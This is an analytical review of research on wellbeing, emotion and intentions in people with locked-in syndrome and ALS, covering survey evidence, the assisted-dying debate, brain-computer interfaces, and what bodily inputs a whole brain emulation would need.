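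The follow-up doesn't provide independent support for the French survey either, because both teams recruited patients through the same association at about the same time, and many people probably answered both questionnaires. Even so, 67% of Rousseau's respondents wanted resuscitation in 2007, compared with 42% of Bruno's. Differences in wording or in who replied could explain the gap, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

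Eleven of the 39 people had developed chronic pain or begun to need a feeding tube, breathing tube or catheter by 2013. They rated their lives at 0.8 on average, compared with 1.6 for the others. The difference was not significant, but with only 11 people in this group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. People who communicated through a yes-no code also gave lower ratings, but this link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for suicidal thoughts.

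### Two scales, two different pictures

In both French studies, carers may have helped with the answers. Eye-tracking can avoid this. Aust, Linse and colleagues' *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (2022) studied 15 German patients with ALS who were almost completely paralysed but could still control their eyes. The patients chose their answers by looking at them on a screen, while another researcher interviewed their partners in a separate room.

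The study measured quality of life on two scales. The McGill Single-Item Scale asks for one rating of overall quality of life, from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). On the SEIQoL-DW, people choose the five areas of life that matter most to them, then rate how important each area is and how satisfied they are with it. The score is their average satisfaction, weighted by importance. The median was 4 out of 10 on the McGill scale and 66 out of 100 on the SEIQoL-DW, which one of the 15 participants did not complete.

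One person could produce both results. In an invented example, a man considers five areas of life equally important and rates his satisfaction at 100 for his marriage, 90 for his family, 70 for his friends, 60 for his leisure and 10 for his physical health. His SEIQoL score is (100 + 90 + 70 + 60 + 10) / 5 = 66. When he has to give a single rating for his life as a whole, his paralysis may weigh more heavily, and he answers 4.

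Aust and colleagues give a similar explanation. Nearly all the patients chose at least two of family, marriage and friends, and they were usually very satisfied with the first two. But the partners also scored higher on the second scale, with a median of 65 out of 100 compared with 5 out of 10 on the first, so the gap is not specific to LIS. Patients who scored higher on one scale usually scored higher on the other (a correlation of 0.78). However, the two scales gave different results for how well the patients were doing as a group, so neither score on its own can establish that life with LIS is good.

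The patients' ratings were close to their partners', but the partners were under great strain. Seven of the 15 partners had moderate or severe anxiety, compared with only one of the patients. The patients' calm is surprising, since most depended on a ventilator to breathe. Aust and colleagues suggest that people with ALS mainly fear the losses to come, and that these patients had already been through most of them. Nearly half of the patients were also taking antidepressants. Their fear may also have weakened, but the researchers did not ask how strong it was when it came, or compare it with fear before the illness.

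A Polish study, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues' *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019), found a similar conflict between scales. Its 19 locked-in patients with ALS answered by eye-tracker, blinking, or both, except for one who could still speak a little. Eight (42%) scored below zero on the ACSA, but only two (11%) scored below 50, the usual threshold for a satisfactory life, on the SEIQoL.

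Ciećwierska and colleagues report an average ACSA score of 0.29 for 17 Polish locked-in patients, compared with about −0.1 for Poles at earlier stages of ALS. The locked-in patients' ratings were nearly twice as spread out as those of healthy Poles, much as the French patients were divided into two groups. Polish locked-in patients with more severe paralysis did not report lower wellbeing, and the five with no remaining physical function on a standard ALS scale all rated their lives positively.

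| Study | Main cause of LIS | People contacted | People who gave a rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno and colleagues | Stroke | 168 | 65 | ACSA: 47 at zero or above, 18 below |
| Rousseau and colleagues, 2007 | Stroke | 197 | 46 | ACSA: median 1.5 |
| Rousseau and colleagues, 2013 | Stroke | 67 from 2007 | 39 | ACSA: median 3.0 |
| Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues | ALS | 103 | 19 | ACSA: median 1; SEIQoL: median 66 |
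| Aust and colleagues | ALS | 52 candidates | 15 | McGill: median 4; SEIQoL: median 66 |

In the two ALS studies, all 17 Polish patients who were ventilated through a tube in the windpipe said they would choose it again, as did nine of the 11 in Germany. These answers are stronger evidence that the patients wanted to go on living than a satisfaction score would be. But most people who had refused a ventilator had died, so the researchers could not ask them.

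### The 2023 review

In *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that patients' wellbeing was generally reasonable or similar to that of the standard population. They called a result reasonable if it matched a control group or a scale's reference score. For the ACSA, that reference score was zero, more than a point below the averages for healthy Germans and Poles, so the conclusion sounds somewhat more favourable than the evidence.

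The review includes *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden* (2019), by Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, which identified ten people with LIS nationwide, four of whom took part in the interviews and questionnaires. Three of the four scored below zero on a health scale called the EQ-5D, which is supposed to mean a condition worse than death, but the patients had not said that they would rather be dead. The EQ-5D depends heavily on whether people can walk and wash themselves, and its scoring usually reflects how members of the public value such abilities.

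Some of the review's figures on distress are wrong. Yoshiki and colleagues state that 27% to 68% of patients had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia. The 68% seems to be a mistake, because in their table it is the share of Bruno's patients who had *never* had suicidal thoughts. The table's highest figure for thoughts of suicide or euthanasia is 53%, the share of Bruno's patients who had considered euthanasia. Yoshiki and colleagues also report that anxiety and mood disorders fell from 55% to 31% in Rousseau's follow-up, but the 31% were people who had newly developed such problems.

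The anthropologist Fernando Vidal told Undark that wellbeing surveys tend to miss how people with LIS experience their moods, values and relationships. Longer interviews can capture some of this. For *A qualitative study of a life story* (2024), Mona Lisa Hordila and her colleagues interviewed a 54-year-old man with LIS and his wife, and studied his autobiographical writing. But a study of one couple can't show how common their experience is.

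### Why are the ratings so high?

Many people with severe disabilities rate their lives as good or excellent, although most outsiders would not want to live as they do. Researchers call this the disability paradox. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, notes that it also occurs in people with cancer, stroke and brain injury. Either the patients' lives are better than outsiders think, or the ratings are too high.

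People may really adapt. Julio Lopes, who had a stroke in 1993, now lives in Paris with a carer always on hand, goes to the theatre and has written a book. He told Undark that he was happier than he had ever thought possible in his situation. In the French survey, people who had lived with LIS longer tended to be happier, which fits this explanation, but only two of the four studies in the review that looked for such a link found one. Fifteen Italian patients became less anxious and depressed between the first and fourth months after a stroke, but they also learned to use a communication aid in that time.

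A second explanation is response shift, a change in people's standards, their priorities or what they mean by a good life. A man who once rated a day in bed 2 out of 10 might now rate it 6 because he has known worse, even though it may feel no better. He might also come to care more about talking to his daughter than about playing football, or decide that a good life is mostly a matter of being loved.

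Only some of these changes make a rating misleading. If the man's standards have dropped, his 6 can't be compared with ratings he gave before the stroke. But if he now cares most about his daughter and sees her every day, he has adapted, and his life really is going better by his own priorities. Graham argues from other research that shifting standards can't be the main reason patients and healthy people disagree. The ACSA should also limit such shifts, though people's memories of their best and worst periods may change too.

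Deaths after the first few months can explain only a small part of the French result. If unhappy patients die sooner, people with LIS will seem to grow happier over time even if nobody does. But according to Rousseau and colleagues, about 83% of patients live at least ten years once they are stable. Suppose that 17 of 100 stable patients die within ten years, that all 17 were unhappy, and that nobody's happiness changed. For 72% of the 83 survivors to be happy, about 60 of the original 100 would have had to be happy from the start.

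Deaths soon after the stroke are much more common, and the neurologist Steven Laureys, a co-author of the French survey, says that many of the deaths he sees in intensive care happen after doctors decide not to intervene. If doctors are more willing to treat patients with devoted families, the survivors will have more support than a typical patient would.

Carers may also affect the answers. Bruno and colleagues asked helpers not to influence patients, but a patient who depends on his wife for everything may not want to tell her he is miserable. Rousseau and colleagues did not record whether patients or carers had filled in the form. In *Impairment, activity, participation, life satisfaction, and survival in persons with locked-in syndrome*, Doble, Haig and colleagues (2003) followed up 29 people after 11 years. Sixteen had died, and the researchers interviewed one survivor and the carers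 of 11 others.

If carers gave their own opinion instead of the patient's, this would not necessarily have made the ratings too high. In a study led by the neuroscientist Dorothée Lulé, 89 people with ALS rated their own quality of life, 86 carers rated the person they looked after, and 102 healthy people rated an imaginary patient. Both the carers and the healthy people thought patients were more depressed and had a worse quality of life than the patients reported.

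On the SEIQoL, eight of the German partners underestimated the patient's wellbeing and six overestimated it. They mostly underestimated the happier patients and overestimated the less happy ones, as one would expect if they couldn't tell how happy the patient was and guessed near the middle. Partners with more symptoms of depression gave patients lower ratings on the McGill scale, so some may have been projecting their own unhappiness.

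Healthy people also have trouble imagining daily life with a disability. Graham describes a "focusing illusion", in which they think about what a disabled person has lost and forget what stays the same, such as music, jokes and family. They also underestimate how well they would adapt. These mistakes probably explain much of the disability paradox, because most patients who answered by eye-tracker, without a carer's help, still wanted to go on living. But this explanation doesn't establish that 72% is the right figure for people with LIS in general.

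### Should people who want to die have to wait?

Bruno and colleagues argue that doctors should propose a waiting period when someone who has recently become locked-in asks to die. Laws that allow assisted dying usually require the person's suffering to be unbearable and irreversible. The researchers think nobody can know whether the suffering is irreversible until the person's wellbeing has settled, which may take up to a year. In the meantime, they say, doctors should respond with sympathy and explain that, with good care, the person has a considerable chance of becoming happy again.

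Savulescu agrees that people should know about adaptation and that it makes sense to wait, but he objects to forcing them to wait. He thinks that if a competent person understands the research and still doesn't want to wait, doctors should allow that person to die, and that keeping them alive would be "hard paternalism". He compares this to the case of Jehovah's Witnesses, who may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion even if they would have a perfectly good life after it.

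The surveys can't settle this disagreement, which is partly about whether a person's present wishes should outweigh their likely future happiness. They also provide weaker support for waiting than they may appear to, because Bruno and colleagues questioned only people who had been locked-in for more than a year and did not establish how many had asked to die at first and later changed their minds. Researchers would have to follow people from the first weeks of the condition to find that out.

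In the six-year follow-up, wishes changed in both directions. One person who had wanted euthanasia in 2007 no longer wanted it in 2013, and eight of 23 people who had wanted resuscitation in 2007 no longer did. Anyone who doubts an early request to die because people change their minds should therefore also keep asking those who wanted resuscitation whether they still do.

Savulescu treats assisted dying differently from refusing treatment. He thinks doctors need a reason to help someone die beyond the person's wish to die, and that they have one if the person is unhappy and lacks objective goods such as close relationships and achievements. He worries that people can adapt to terrible circumstances and come to accept very bad lives, but he would still help anyone who wants to go on living. Some readers of his post replied that his reasoning about adaptation is circular, because it assumes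 a life can be bad for someone who experiences it as good.

A waiting period would not have resolved the case of Tony Nicklinson, a British man who became locked-in after a stroke in 2005. According to Daily Maverick (2012), he first said he wanted to die two years after the stroke. Five years later, he still wanted to die and was asking the High Court for permission, spelling out his words by blinking at an alphabet board.

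## What happens to emotions, wants and values in people who are locked in?

People with locked-in syndrome (LIS) often seem less frightened than an outsider would expect. Damasio argued in *The feeling of what happens* (1999) that this is because their bodies can no longer act out fear. If he was right, some of the contentment people with LIS report may reflect a loss of emotion. But patients have also described intense grief and rage, and limited experimental evidence suggests that people locked in after a stroke still respond emotionally to what they see.

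### Why would paralysis make someone calm?

Damasio relied on books that patients had dictated by blinking. He found that the patients described sadness, joy and sometimes a tranquillity that was new to them. They were frustrated by their situation but did not report terror, whereas many healthy people panic in a brain scanner or a crowded lift.

His explanation is that LIS breaks the body loop. The brain can still start an emotional reaction, but the body can no longer carry it out, so the brain can only imitate the reaction through the as-if body loop. Most signals from the body still arrive, and he suspected that patients feel some of them as calm and harmonious. He added that patients feel stiff and cramped when nobody has moved them for hours, but seem to suffer less from it than one would expect.

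Damasio compared people with locked-in syndrome (LIS) with surgical patients who are paralysed by a drug such as curare before the anaesthetic takes effect, and so are still conscious. Curare stops the muscles of the face and limbs from contracting, but the organs can still respond to autonomic commands. These patients are less calm than people with LIS, and Damasio thought these organ responses might explain the difference. He concluded that the real body loop matters more for feeling than the as-if loop.

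The two situations differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion. A patient who is awake but paralysed during surgery may expect to feel the operation, has had no warning and does not know how long the paralysis will last. The people with LIS wrote their accounts months or years after their strokes. A fairer comparison would be between surgical patients and people in their first hours of LIS, before anyone has noticed that they are awake. Older curare-like drugs also partly block the relays that carry autonomic commands to the organs, so the surgical patients' bodies may have reacted less than Damasio assumed.

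His explanation also works only if the stroke cuts autonomic commands along with voluntary ones, but the usual damage, at the front of the pons, leaves most autonomic pathways intact. Emotional movements can survive too. In *Disembodied Mind*, Pistoia, Cornia and colleagues (2016) cite a report on four people with LIS who had fits of laughing and crying. These fits show that the brain can sometimes move the face and throat in an emotional way when the person cannot move them at will, but they do not prove that the person feels amused or sad.

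Researchers could test Damasio's explanation by recording patients' heart rate and sweating during a frightening film and asking them how afraid they felt. If their bodies reacted normally but they felt little fear, the loss of the body loop could not explain why, unless feedback from the muscles matters far more than feedback from the organs.

### Grief, rage and the wish to speak

*The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, the best-known book by someone with LIS, suggests that its author's emotions had not faded. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had a stroke in 1995 and dictated the book by blinking his left eyelid. He describes a Father's Day outing when his son sat close to him and he could not reach out to ruffle the boy's hair. He wept, and a hoarse rattle from his throat startled his son. He also writes that being washed like a baby could seem funny to him one day and unbearably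 sad the next.

Julia Tavalaro spent six years in a New York hospital before a therapist realised she was conscious. In her memoir, *Look Up for Yes*, she recalls her rage at the staff who treated her as if she were not there.

According to Sara Adaes's *Locked-in Syndrome – Consciously Voiceless and Paralyzed* (2015), patients say the worst part of the condition is an anxious desire to move or speak. *Psychiatric Times* also mentions frustration, depression and suicidal feelings.

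The low anxiety that Aust and colleagues found in their German patients with ALS gives Damasio some support. But those patients had become paralyzed gradually, and many were taking antidepressants.

These accounts rule out a general loss of emotion, but they don't quite refute Damasio, who accepted that patients feel sadness and joy. His claim was about terror, and the memoirs are poor evidence on that because a person in constant terror is unlikely to spend months dictating one. Fear may also fade for ordinary reasons. After a year in the same bed, with nurses who can read his blinks, a patient has less to fear than he did on the first morning.

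### Reading faces without moving one's own

LIS also offers a way to test whether people need to move their own faces to understand other people's expressions. Many psychologists think we recognise a scowl partly by imitating it slightly or simulating the movement in the brain, which gives us a sense of how it feels.

Pistoia, Conson and colleagues (2010), in *Impaired Conscious Recognition of Negative Facial Expressions in Patients with Locked-in Syndrome*, asked patients who could not voluntarily move their faces to name the emotions in photographs. The patients recognised happiness and surprise accurately but were worse than healthy people at recognising negative emotions, which they tended to confuse with one another. They also rated their own emotional responses to pictures of complex scenes, and these responses were adequate.

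The patients' normal responses to scenes are probably the best experimental evidence against Damasio's explanation. If emotion needs a body that can act it out, these patients should have felt less when they looked at upsetting scenes. But looking at a picture is much milder than facing real danger, so we can't conclude much about terror from this result.

The difficulty with faces is harder to interpret. The patients had trouble with negative expressions but not with smiles, and they should have had trouble with both if people recognise every expression by imitating it. Happiness is usually the easiest expression to recognise because a smile looks unlike the other expressions, whereas anger, disgust, fear and sadness share more features. A mild problem with attention, or with moving the eyes around a face, would therefore be more likely to affect recognition of negative expressions.

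Pistoia and her colleagues later scanned the brains of 11 people with classic LIS, on average nine months after the injury, and 44 healthy people. The patients had less tissue in the insula on both sides and in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. The researchers suspect that these areas shrink because the patients no longer use them to move or to imagine moving. This fits earlier tests, in which people with LIS had trouble imagining a hand rotating but could mentally rotate geometrical figures as well as healthy people.

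The insula may add to the strength of some emotions, so losing tissue there could eventually weaken those emotions in someone whose body still sends normal signals. But the researchers did not test the patients' thinking or emotions. They also scanned each patient only once, so the differences might have existed before the injury, or come from the stroke or accident rather than from months of paralysis.

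### Faces that have never moved

People with LIS had decades of practice at smiling and frowning before their strokes, but people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition in which the facial nerves do not develop properly, have had partial or complete facial paralysis since birth. People with Moebius syndrome can therefore help test the developmental claim that the brain needs feedback from the body to learn its emotions, though only for feedback from the face.

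*Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* (Nicolini, Manini and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with nine children who had Moebius syndrome, which causes facial paralysis, and 15 who did not. The children, aged about six on average, watched happy, sad and frightening cartoons while a heat-sensitive camera measured the temperature of the tip of the nose, which changes as autonomic nerves narrow or widen its blood vessels. The temperature changed by an average of 0.15 degrees in the children with Moebius syndrome and 0.26 degrees in the others. The researchers concluded that facial paralysis weakens emotional experience.

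The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers asked the children how they felt, but most didn't answer. The groups differed only when the researchers ignored whether the nose had warmed or cooled, and even then the difference was barely significant. Moebius syndrome can also affect other cranial nerves, including the vagus, so weaker autonomic reactions might come from the condition itself rather than from a lack of facial feedback.

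The children with the syndrome were also much worse at picking out emotions in drawings of faces, averaging 2.6 right out of five compared with 4.8. But the gap was far smaller in older children. In *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation*, De Stefani, Ardizzi and colleagues (2019) tested eight children with the syndrome and 18 without it, aged nine on average. The children watched ten short clips of faces changing expression. Those with the syndrome were right 92% of the time and the others 97%, and both groups were equally fast.

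*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* found that some adults with Moebius syndrome recognised other people's expressions as well as the comparison group did. People with the syndrome also tried to make six expressions themselves, but others usually couldn't identify them from pictures. The most successful was one participant's expression of anger, which only 36% recognised. The adults who recognised expressions well may have learned to look for cues such as upturned corners of the mouth. If so, facial feedback is at most one of several ways to learn the skill.

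Recognising an emotion in someone else is also different from feeling it. The largest test of whether facial movement affects feeling is the Many Smiles Collaboration's *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (2022), with 3,878 participants in 19 countries. Some participants copied the smiles of actors in photographs, and others followed instructions to raise their cheeks and the corners of their lips. Both groups reported slightly more happiness than when they kept a neutral expression, even when they had nothing pleasant to look at. A third method, holding a pen between the teeth to force a smile, had no clear effect.

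Facial movement therefore seems able to both start and strengthen a mild feeling of happiness. The researchers used a cover story and unrelated tasks to hide their purpose, but some participants may have guessed it, and most people who smile on request know that they are smiling. The effect was small. If it is also small for fear and grief, a person with LIS would lose only a little emotional intensity because their face is still.

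### Why is emotion in ALS harder to interpret?

The evidence that emotion changes is stronger in ALS than in LIS after a stroke, but paralysis is probably not the main cause of the changes. *Emotional Processing and Experience in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Carelli, Solca and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 41 studies, most of them small. The most consistent finding was that patients had trouble recognising negative expressions, as in LIS. The few studies of patients' self-reported feelings suggested that emotional reactions weaken as the disease progresses and that patients see emotional material more positively.

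In one study, patients tended to rate both very calming and very exciting pictures as closer to neutral than healthy people did. In another, patients felt more joy than healthy people when they watched emotional films, but their reactions had weakened a year later. In a third, patients found some of the most forbidding faces more approachable than other people did. But this positive tendency is not universal. In a later study of faces, 61% of patients gave unusual answers. Some of them trusted people whom healthy people would avoid, while others were suspicious of people who seemed friendly to everyone else.

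When Lulé and colleagues measured autonomic responses to emotional pictures, patients with ALS did not differ from healthy people. If a loss of bodily feedback had caused the milder ratings, the patients' bodies should also have reacted less.

A more likely cause is damage to the brain itself. ALS overlaps with frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the frontal and temporal lobes that can make people indifferent, tactless or emotionally flat. Some people with ALS develop this dementia, and many more have milder changes in thinking or behaviour. Most of the studies left out people with dementia, but only two also left out those with mild cognitive impairment. In one study, patients' arousal ratings and insula activity both fell over six months. Paralysis and brain damage both get worse in that time, so either could have caused the decline.

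Carelli and colleagues say it is unclear from the evidence how far cognitive or behavioural impairment explains the changes. A comparison with stroke patients helps a little. Pistoia's patients could not move their faces or limbs at all, but their emotional responses to scenes were adequate. If paralysis by itself blunted emotion, they should have been affected at least as badly as people with ALS, most of whom can still move when they take part in such studies. A direct comparison would use the same pictures and rating scales for both groups.

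The distinction also matters for studies of wellbeing. A locked-in person with ALS who reports little anxiety may have adapted well, may be taking an effective drug, or may have lost some capacity for fear because the disease has reached the frontal lobes.

### Identity and values

People can still have strong emotions when they no longer feel like the same person. In *From armchair to wheelchair*, Marie-Christine Nizzi and colleagues (2012) used a questionnaire to ask 44 people with locked-in syndrome about their sense of identity, their perception of their bodies and the meaning they found in life. According to Yoshiki and colleagues, the patients all lived at home and answered by blinking.

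Patients' sense of identity was related to both of the other parts. Nizzi and colleagues concluded that the paralysed body remains an important part of who patients feel they are. Most people with LIS can still feel their bodies, so it is not surprising that they identify with them rather than thinking of themselves as pure minds.

The researchers also gave the questionnaire to 20 healthy medical professionals of similar age, whose answers about meaning in life differed from the patients'. The researchers concluded that carers are poor at predicting what patients experience.

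This study doesn't show which values became more or less important to patients, because each person answered only once, after becoming locked in. The direction of cause behind the correlations is also unclear. Finding little meaning in life may lead people to feel that they have changed, or feeling changed may make life seem less meaningful.

The importance that Aust's patients gave to family, marriage and friends doesn't show that their values changed either. Healthy people often choose the same things, and the patients may have done so before they fell ill.

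Researchers could study how values change directly in people with ALS, who usually have years of warning before they become locked in. They could ask people to rank their values soon after diagnosis and again when they can move only their eyes. They would also need to test for frontal damage, since a new indifference to money or status could be a symptom of it rather than a sign of wisdom.

### Do goals die out if nothing comes of them?

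People with classic locked-in syndrome can still affect the world by blinking, but people in the completely locked-in state cannot do even that. Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer (2008) suggested in *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis* that goal-directed thinking may then gradually disappear.

Kübler and Birbaumer based this idea on extinction, a well-established effect in studies of learning. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will stop pressing if the food no longer comes. They thought the same might happen to intentions. Suppose a man wants someone to turn his head. He tries to move and to look at the nurse, but nothing happens. After thousands of such failures, he may stop forming the intention, although he is still awake and can hear.

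The idea would explain a puzzling result from a 2008 analysis of 35 severely ill patients, 29 of them with ALS. All had trained to use a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain activity into commands. Patients with more severe paralysis did worse, but this was entirely because of seven patients in the completely locked-in state, none of whom learned even to answer yes or no. Among the others, the degree of paralysis made no difference. Murguialday (2011) still described communication in the completely locked-in state as impossible.

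The seven failures have many possible explanations, however, and nobody could ask the patients whether they still wanted anything. Some of them may have been unconscious, asleep or unable to hear the instructions well. The disease may have damaged the brain areas that produced the signals, or the devices may have been too crude.

Extinction also differs from losing a desire. A rat that has stopped pressing the lever will still eat if someone gives it food, and it usually resumes pressing soon after the lever starts working again. Similarly, a completely locked-in man might stop trying to call the nurse but still want her to come, and he might resume trying once a device made his attempts work. Some thoughts, such as remembering a song or planning a story, are also rewarding without any movement. Bauby composed and memorised passages in his head before anyone arrived to write them down.

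There is good evidence that intentions can survive years without visible effect. Graham describes a man doctors had presumed to be in a vegetative state for 12 years. In a brain scanner, he answered 12 questions by imagining one activity for yes and another for no. He gave his own name and that of a care worker he had met only after his injury. He also indicated that he was not in pain and enjoyed watching hockey on television. Answering required him to understand each question, choose an answer and keep imagining the right activity, which is goal-directed thinking.

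Emotional understanding may also survive. Another patient had been unresponsive for 16 years when researchers showed him a suspenseful film about a child with a gun. His brain activity closely tracked that of healthy viewers, which suggests he was following the plot and perhaps felt the suspense. Carelli and colleagues report that in two completely locked-in patients, one with ALS, the brain's electrical responses to sad and joyful exclamations differed, though this doesn't show that the patients felt anything.

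These cases show that some people who can't act still have goals. They don't show how often people in this state lose their goals, because only about 15% of patients with a diagnosis like the first man's respond to instructions in a scanner. The others may be unconscious, unable to do the task or no longer trying.

### Spelling from the completely locked-in state

In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues reported that four completely locked-in people had answered yes-or-no questions through changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Headlines included MIT Technology Review's "Deeply Paralyzed Patients Say They Want to Live". *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in 2019 after an investigation by Germany's main research funder found that the data were incomplete, so the paper is not evidence of what such patients want.

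In 2022, Chaudhary, Birbaumer and a larger team published much better evidence in the study of a man with ALS who spelled through electrodes in his motor cortex. For almost three months after the operation, he could not control the device by attempting or imagining movement. The researchers then played him a tone that rose and fell with the firing of his neurons, and he soon learned to change its pitch. To spell, he answered yes with a high tone or no with a low one as a computer read out groups of letters and then single letters.

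He spelled about one letter a minute. He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them (41%). His messages included requests for particular foods, a head massage from his mother and loud music by a band he liked. He told his young son that he loved him and asked to watch a film with him. He also suggested improvements to the device.

These messages are hard to dismiss despite the retraction. Chance alone would get half of yes-or-no answers right, but it would not produce a request for curry with potatoes. The messages are also more informative than a wellbeing score, because the man chose the subjects himself. He still had preferences, affection for his family and plans for the evening.

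The case is an imperfect test of the extinction hypothesis because his intentions had not gone without effect for long. He had lost reliable control of his eyes only shortly before the operation. His spelling later deteriorated until he mostly answered yes-or-no questions. Scar tissue around the electrodes, the progress of the disease or a loss of goal-directed thinking could each explain the decline.

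A Dutch woman's case makes the disease a more plausible cause. Mariska Vansteensel and colleagues report in *Longevity of a Brain–Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2024) that she used an implant at home for seven years. She relied on it more as her eye control failed, but eventually she could no longer operate it reliably. The device still worked, but her brain signals had weakened and scans showed that her brain had shrunk. Her intentions had kept producing effects through the implant, so extinction is unlikely to have started the decline.

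Newer implants are much faster. In 2025, Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues described an implant that turned a woman's attempts at speech into an artificial voice almost immediately. She had been unable to speak since a brainstem stroke. The same year, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with ALS or a brainstem stroke only imagined saying, with up to 74% of words correct. They also found that a device could pick up some words a person had not meant to share, so they tested a password that the person had to imagine before the device would decode anything else. This protection is important for someone who can't shake his head, because others could mistake a passing thought for a request.

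These users could still communicate in other ways, so their success doesn't show what happens to wants in the completely locked-in state. To find out, surgeons would have to implant such devices while people with ALS can still move their eyes, and researchers would have to follow these patients after they lose that ability. If people with a working implant kept making requests while others with similar brain damage had stopped by the time they received one, extinction would be a much more convincing explanation.

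## What would a brain emulation need in place of a body?

A completely locked-in person still has a beating heart, a working gut and hormones in the blood. A brain emulation would have none of these unless its builders simulated them. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposes making one by scanning a particular brain in detail and turning the scan into software. The software has to reproduce the brain's internal workings, not just its output.

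*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

Some people see emulation as a route to AI with human values, because such an AI would have the same architecture as a human mind. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes the hope that emulations could provide more trusted human thinking during a critical period, and mentions that they might later serve as a "ground truth" for human values. Both ideas depend on a person's values surviving the copying. Emulations may also come too late to influence advanced AI, since the Allen Institute's *How far are we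 from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

### Plans for a simulated body

Sandberg and Bostrom's design has three parts: the brain model, a body simulator and an environment simulator. The body simulator turns the brain's motor signals into movement and sends back nerve signals about the state of the body. A robot could replace the body simulator.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) assumes that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. An "adequate" simulated body would provide enough information for the emulation to function and act, while a "convincing" one would feel nearly or exactly like the original body. The roadmap expects an adequate body to be enough for early emulations and does not consider simulating one a major bottleneck. It estimates that modelling about 600 muscles in detail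 would take on the order of a hundred trillion calculations a second.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation might run briefly with little or no body, but that a human one would need a body in the long term. They cite evidence that sensory or motor deprivation causes intellectual and perceptual problems within days. Losing movement alone doesn't seem to cause these problems in people with locked-in syndrome, but they keep most of their sensation.

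A copy of the brain alone would also lack the spinal cord, which contains reflexes and learned patterns of movement. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest attaching a generic cord, though the emulation might need months of subjective time to adapt to it and would be essentially paralysed until then. They doubt that losing the original cord would threaten personal identity, because people with spinal injuries remain the same people. But those people keep their vagus nerve and blood supply, so the comparison covers only the loss of the cord. Copying the original cord would add little work, since it has about one neuron for every ten thousand in the brain.

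The 2025 report adds that builders would have to convert hormones and other signalling molecules into inputs for the model, and it does not settle whether an emulation must include the whole body. It also notes that most models leave out neuromodulation, the process by which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond. Researchers have validated sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of these chemicals. It may therefore be much easier to simulate the amount of a hormone in the blood than its effect on the brain.

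### Inputs that a copied brain would lose

A copied brain would lose seven kinds of information about the body, as well as sight, hearing and other signals from the head. Nobody has tested the possible substitutes below on a human emulation.

| Input | Possible simple stand-in | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal signals | Touch, limb position and pain from a simplified skin and skeleton | How much the signals from the organs matter, and whether silence would cause phantom sensations or pain |
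| Vagal signals | Heartbeat and breathing rhythms, with a signal of fullness after simulated meals | Which signals support motivation, as some seem to in mice |
| Hormones | Daily curves for some, and simple equations for those that respond to meals or stress | How the brain responds to many of them, especially in combination |
| Blood gases | Normal oxygen and carbon dioxide, or a basic lung model | Whether the brain would tolerate levels that its breathing commands could not change |
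| Glucose | A steady normal level, or one that falls between meals | How the brain combines it with hormones and vagal signals to produce hunger |
| Temperature | A steady 37°C in the brain, with skin temperature set by the surroundings | How accurately the model would capture the effects of temperature on different neurons |
| Immune signals | A steady low level, as in good health | How much ordinary immune activity affects mood and energy |

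Sandberg and Bostrom expected that simulating the chemical inputs would take fairly little computing power. They estimated that human metabolism involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over seconds or longer, whereas neurons change within milliseconds.

Builders could not leave the chemicals out, though. A nerve can carry no signal, but a simulated cell that responds to glucose needs a glucose value, and zero represents a deadly shortage. The cells that detect low glucose might then respond as if the emulation were starving, even though software doesn't burn sugar. A badly chosen carbon dioxide level could similarly set off a false suffocation alarm.

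Keeping the emulation's bodily signals constantly at healthy values may also be wrong. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) traces hunger, thirst and fatigue to departures from the body's target levels. If glucose, salt and temperature never changed, the emulation might never have a bodily reason to eat, drink or rest.

### Four kinds of body

Builders could handle the missing inputs in four ways:

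- **No body input.** The nerves from the body are silent, and the chemicals that the brain model can't do without stay at fixed levels.
- **Constant or recorded input.** The brain receives steady signals, or a recording from a living person, whatever it does.
- **A simplified body that reacts.** A limited set of simulated organs responds to the brain's commands and sends back signals that change accordingly.
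- **A full physiological simulation.** The organs, blood, glands, immune system and nerves all interact, in enough detail to give the brain the signals it would normally receive.

Giving an emulation no bodily input would be more extreme than any spinal injury. A recording of a real body's signals would not respond to the emulation, so if the emulation became frightened, the recorded heartbeat would not speed up. The recording could still seem more lifelike than a crude simulated body, since it would contain real heartbeats and breaths. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a demanding test for a full body simulation: connecting a real animal's brain to it and seeing whether it "fools" the animal.

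### A worked example: controlling blood pressure

The baroreflex, which keeps blood pressure steady, shows why it matters whether a simulated body reacts. Rising pressure stretches the walls of large arteries in the neck and chest, and sensors there fire faster. The glossopharyngeal and vagus nerves carry these signals to the brainstem, which slows the heart through other vagus fibres and relaxes the blood vessels by reducing sympathetic activity. Pressure then falls, and the sensors fire more slowly.

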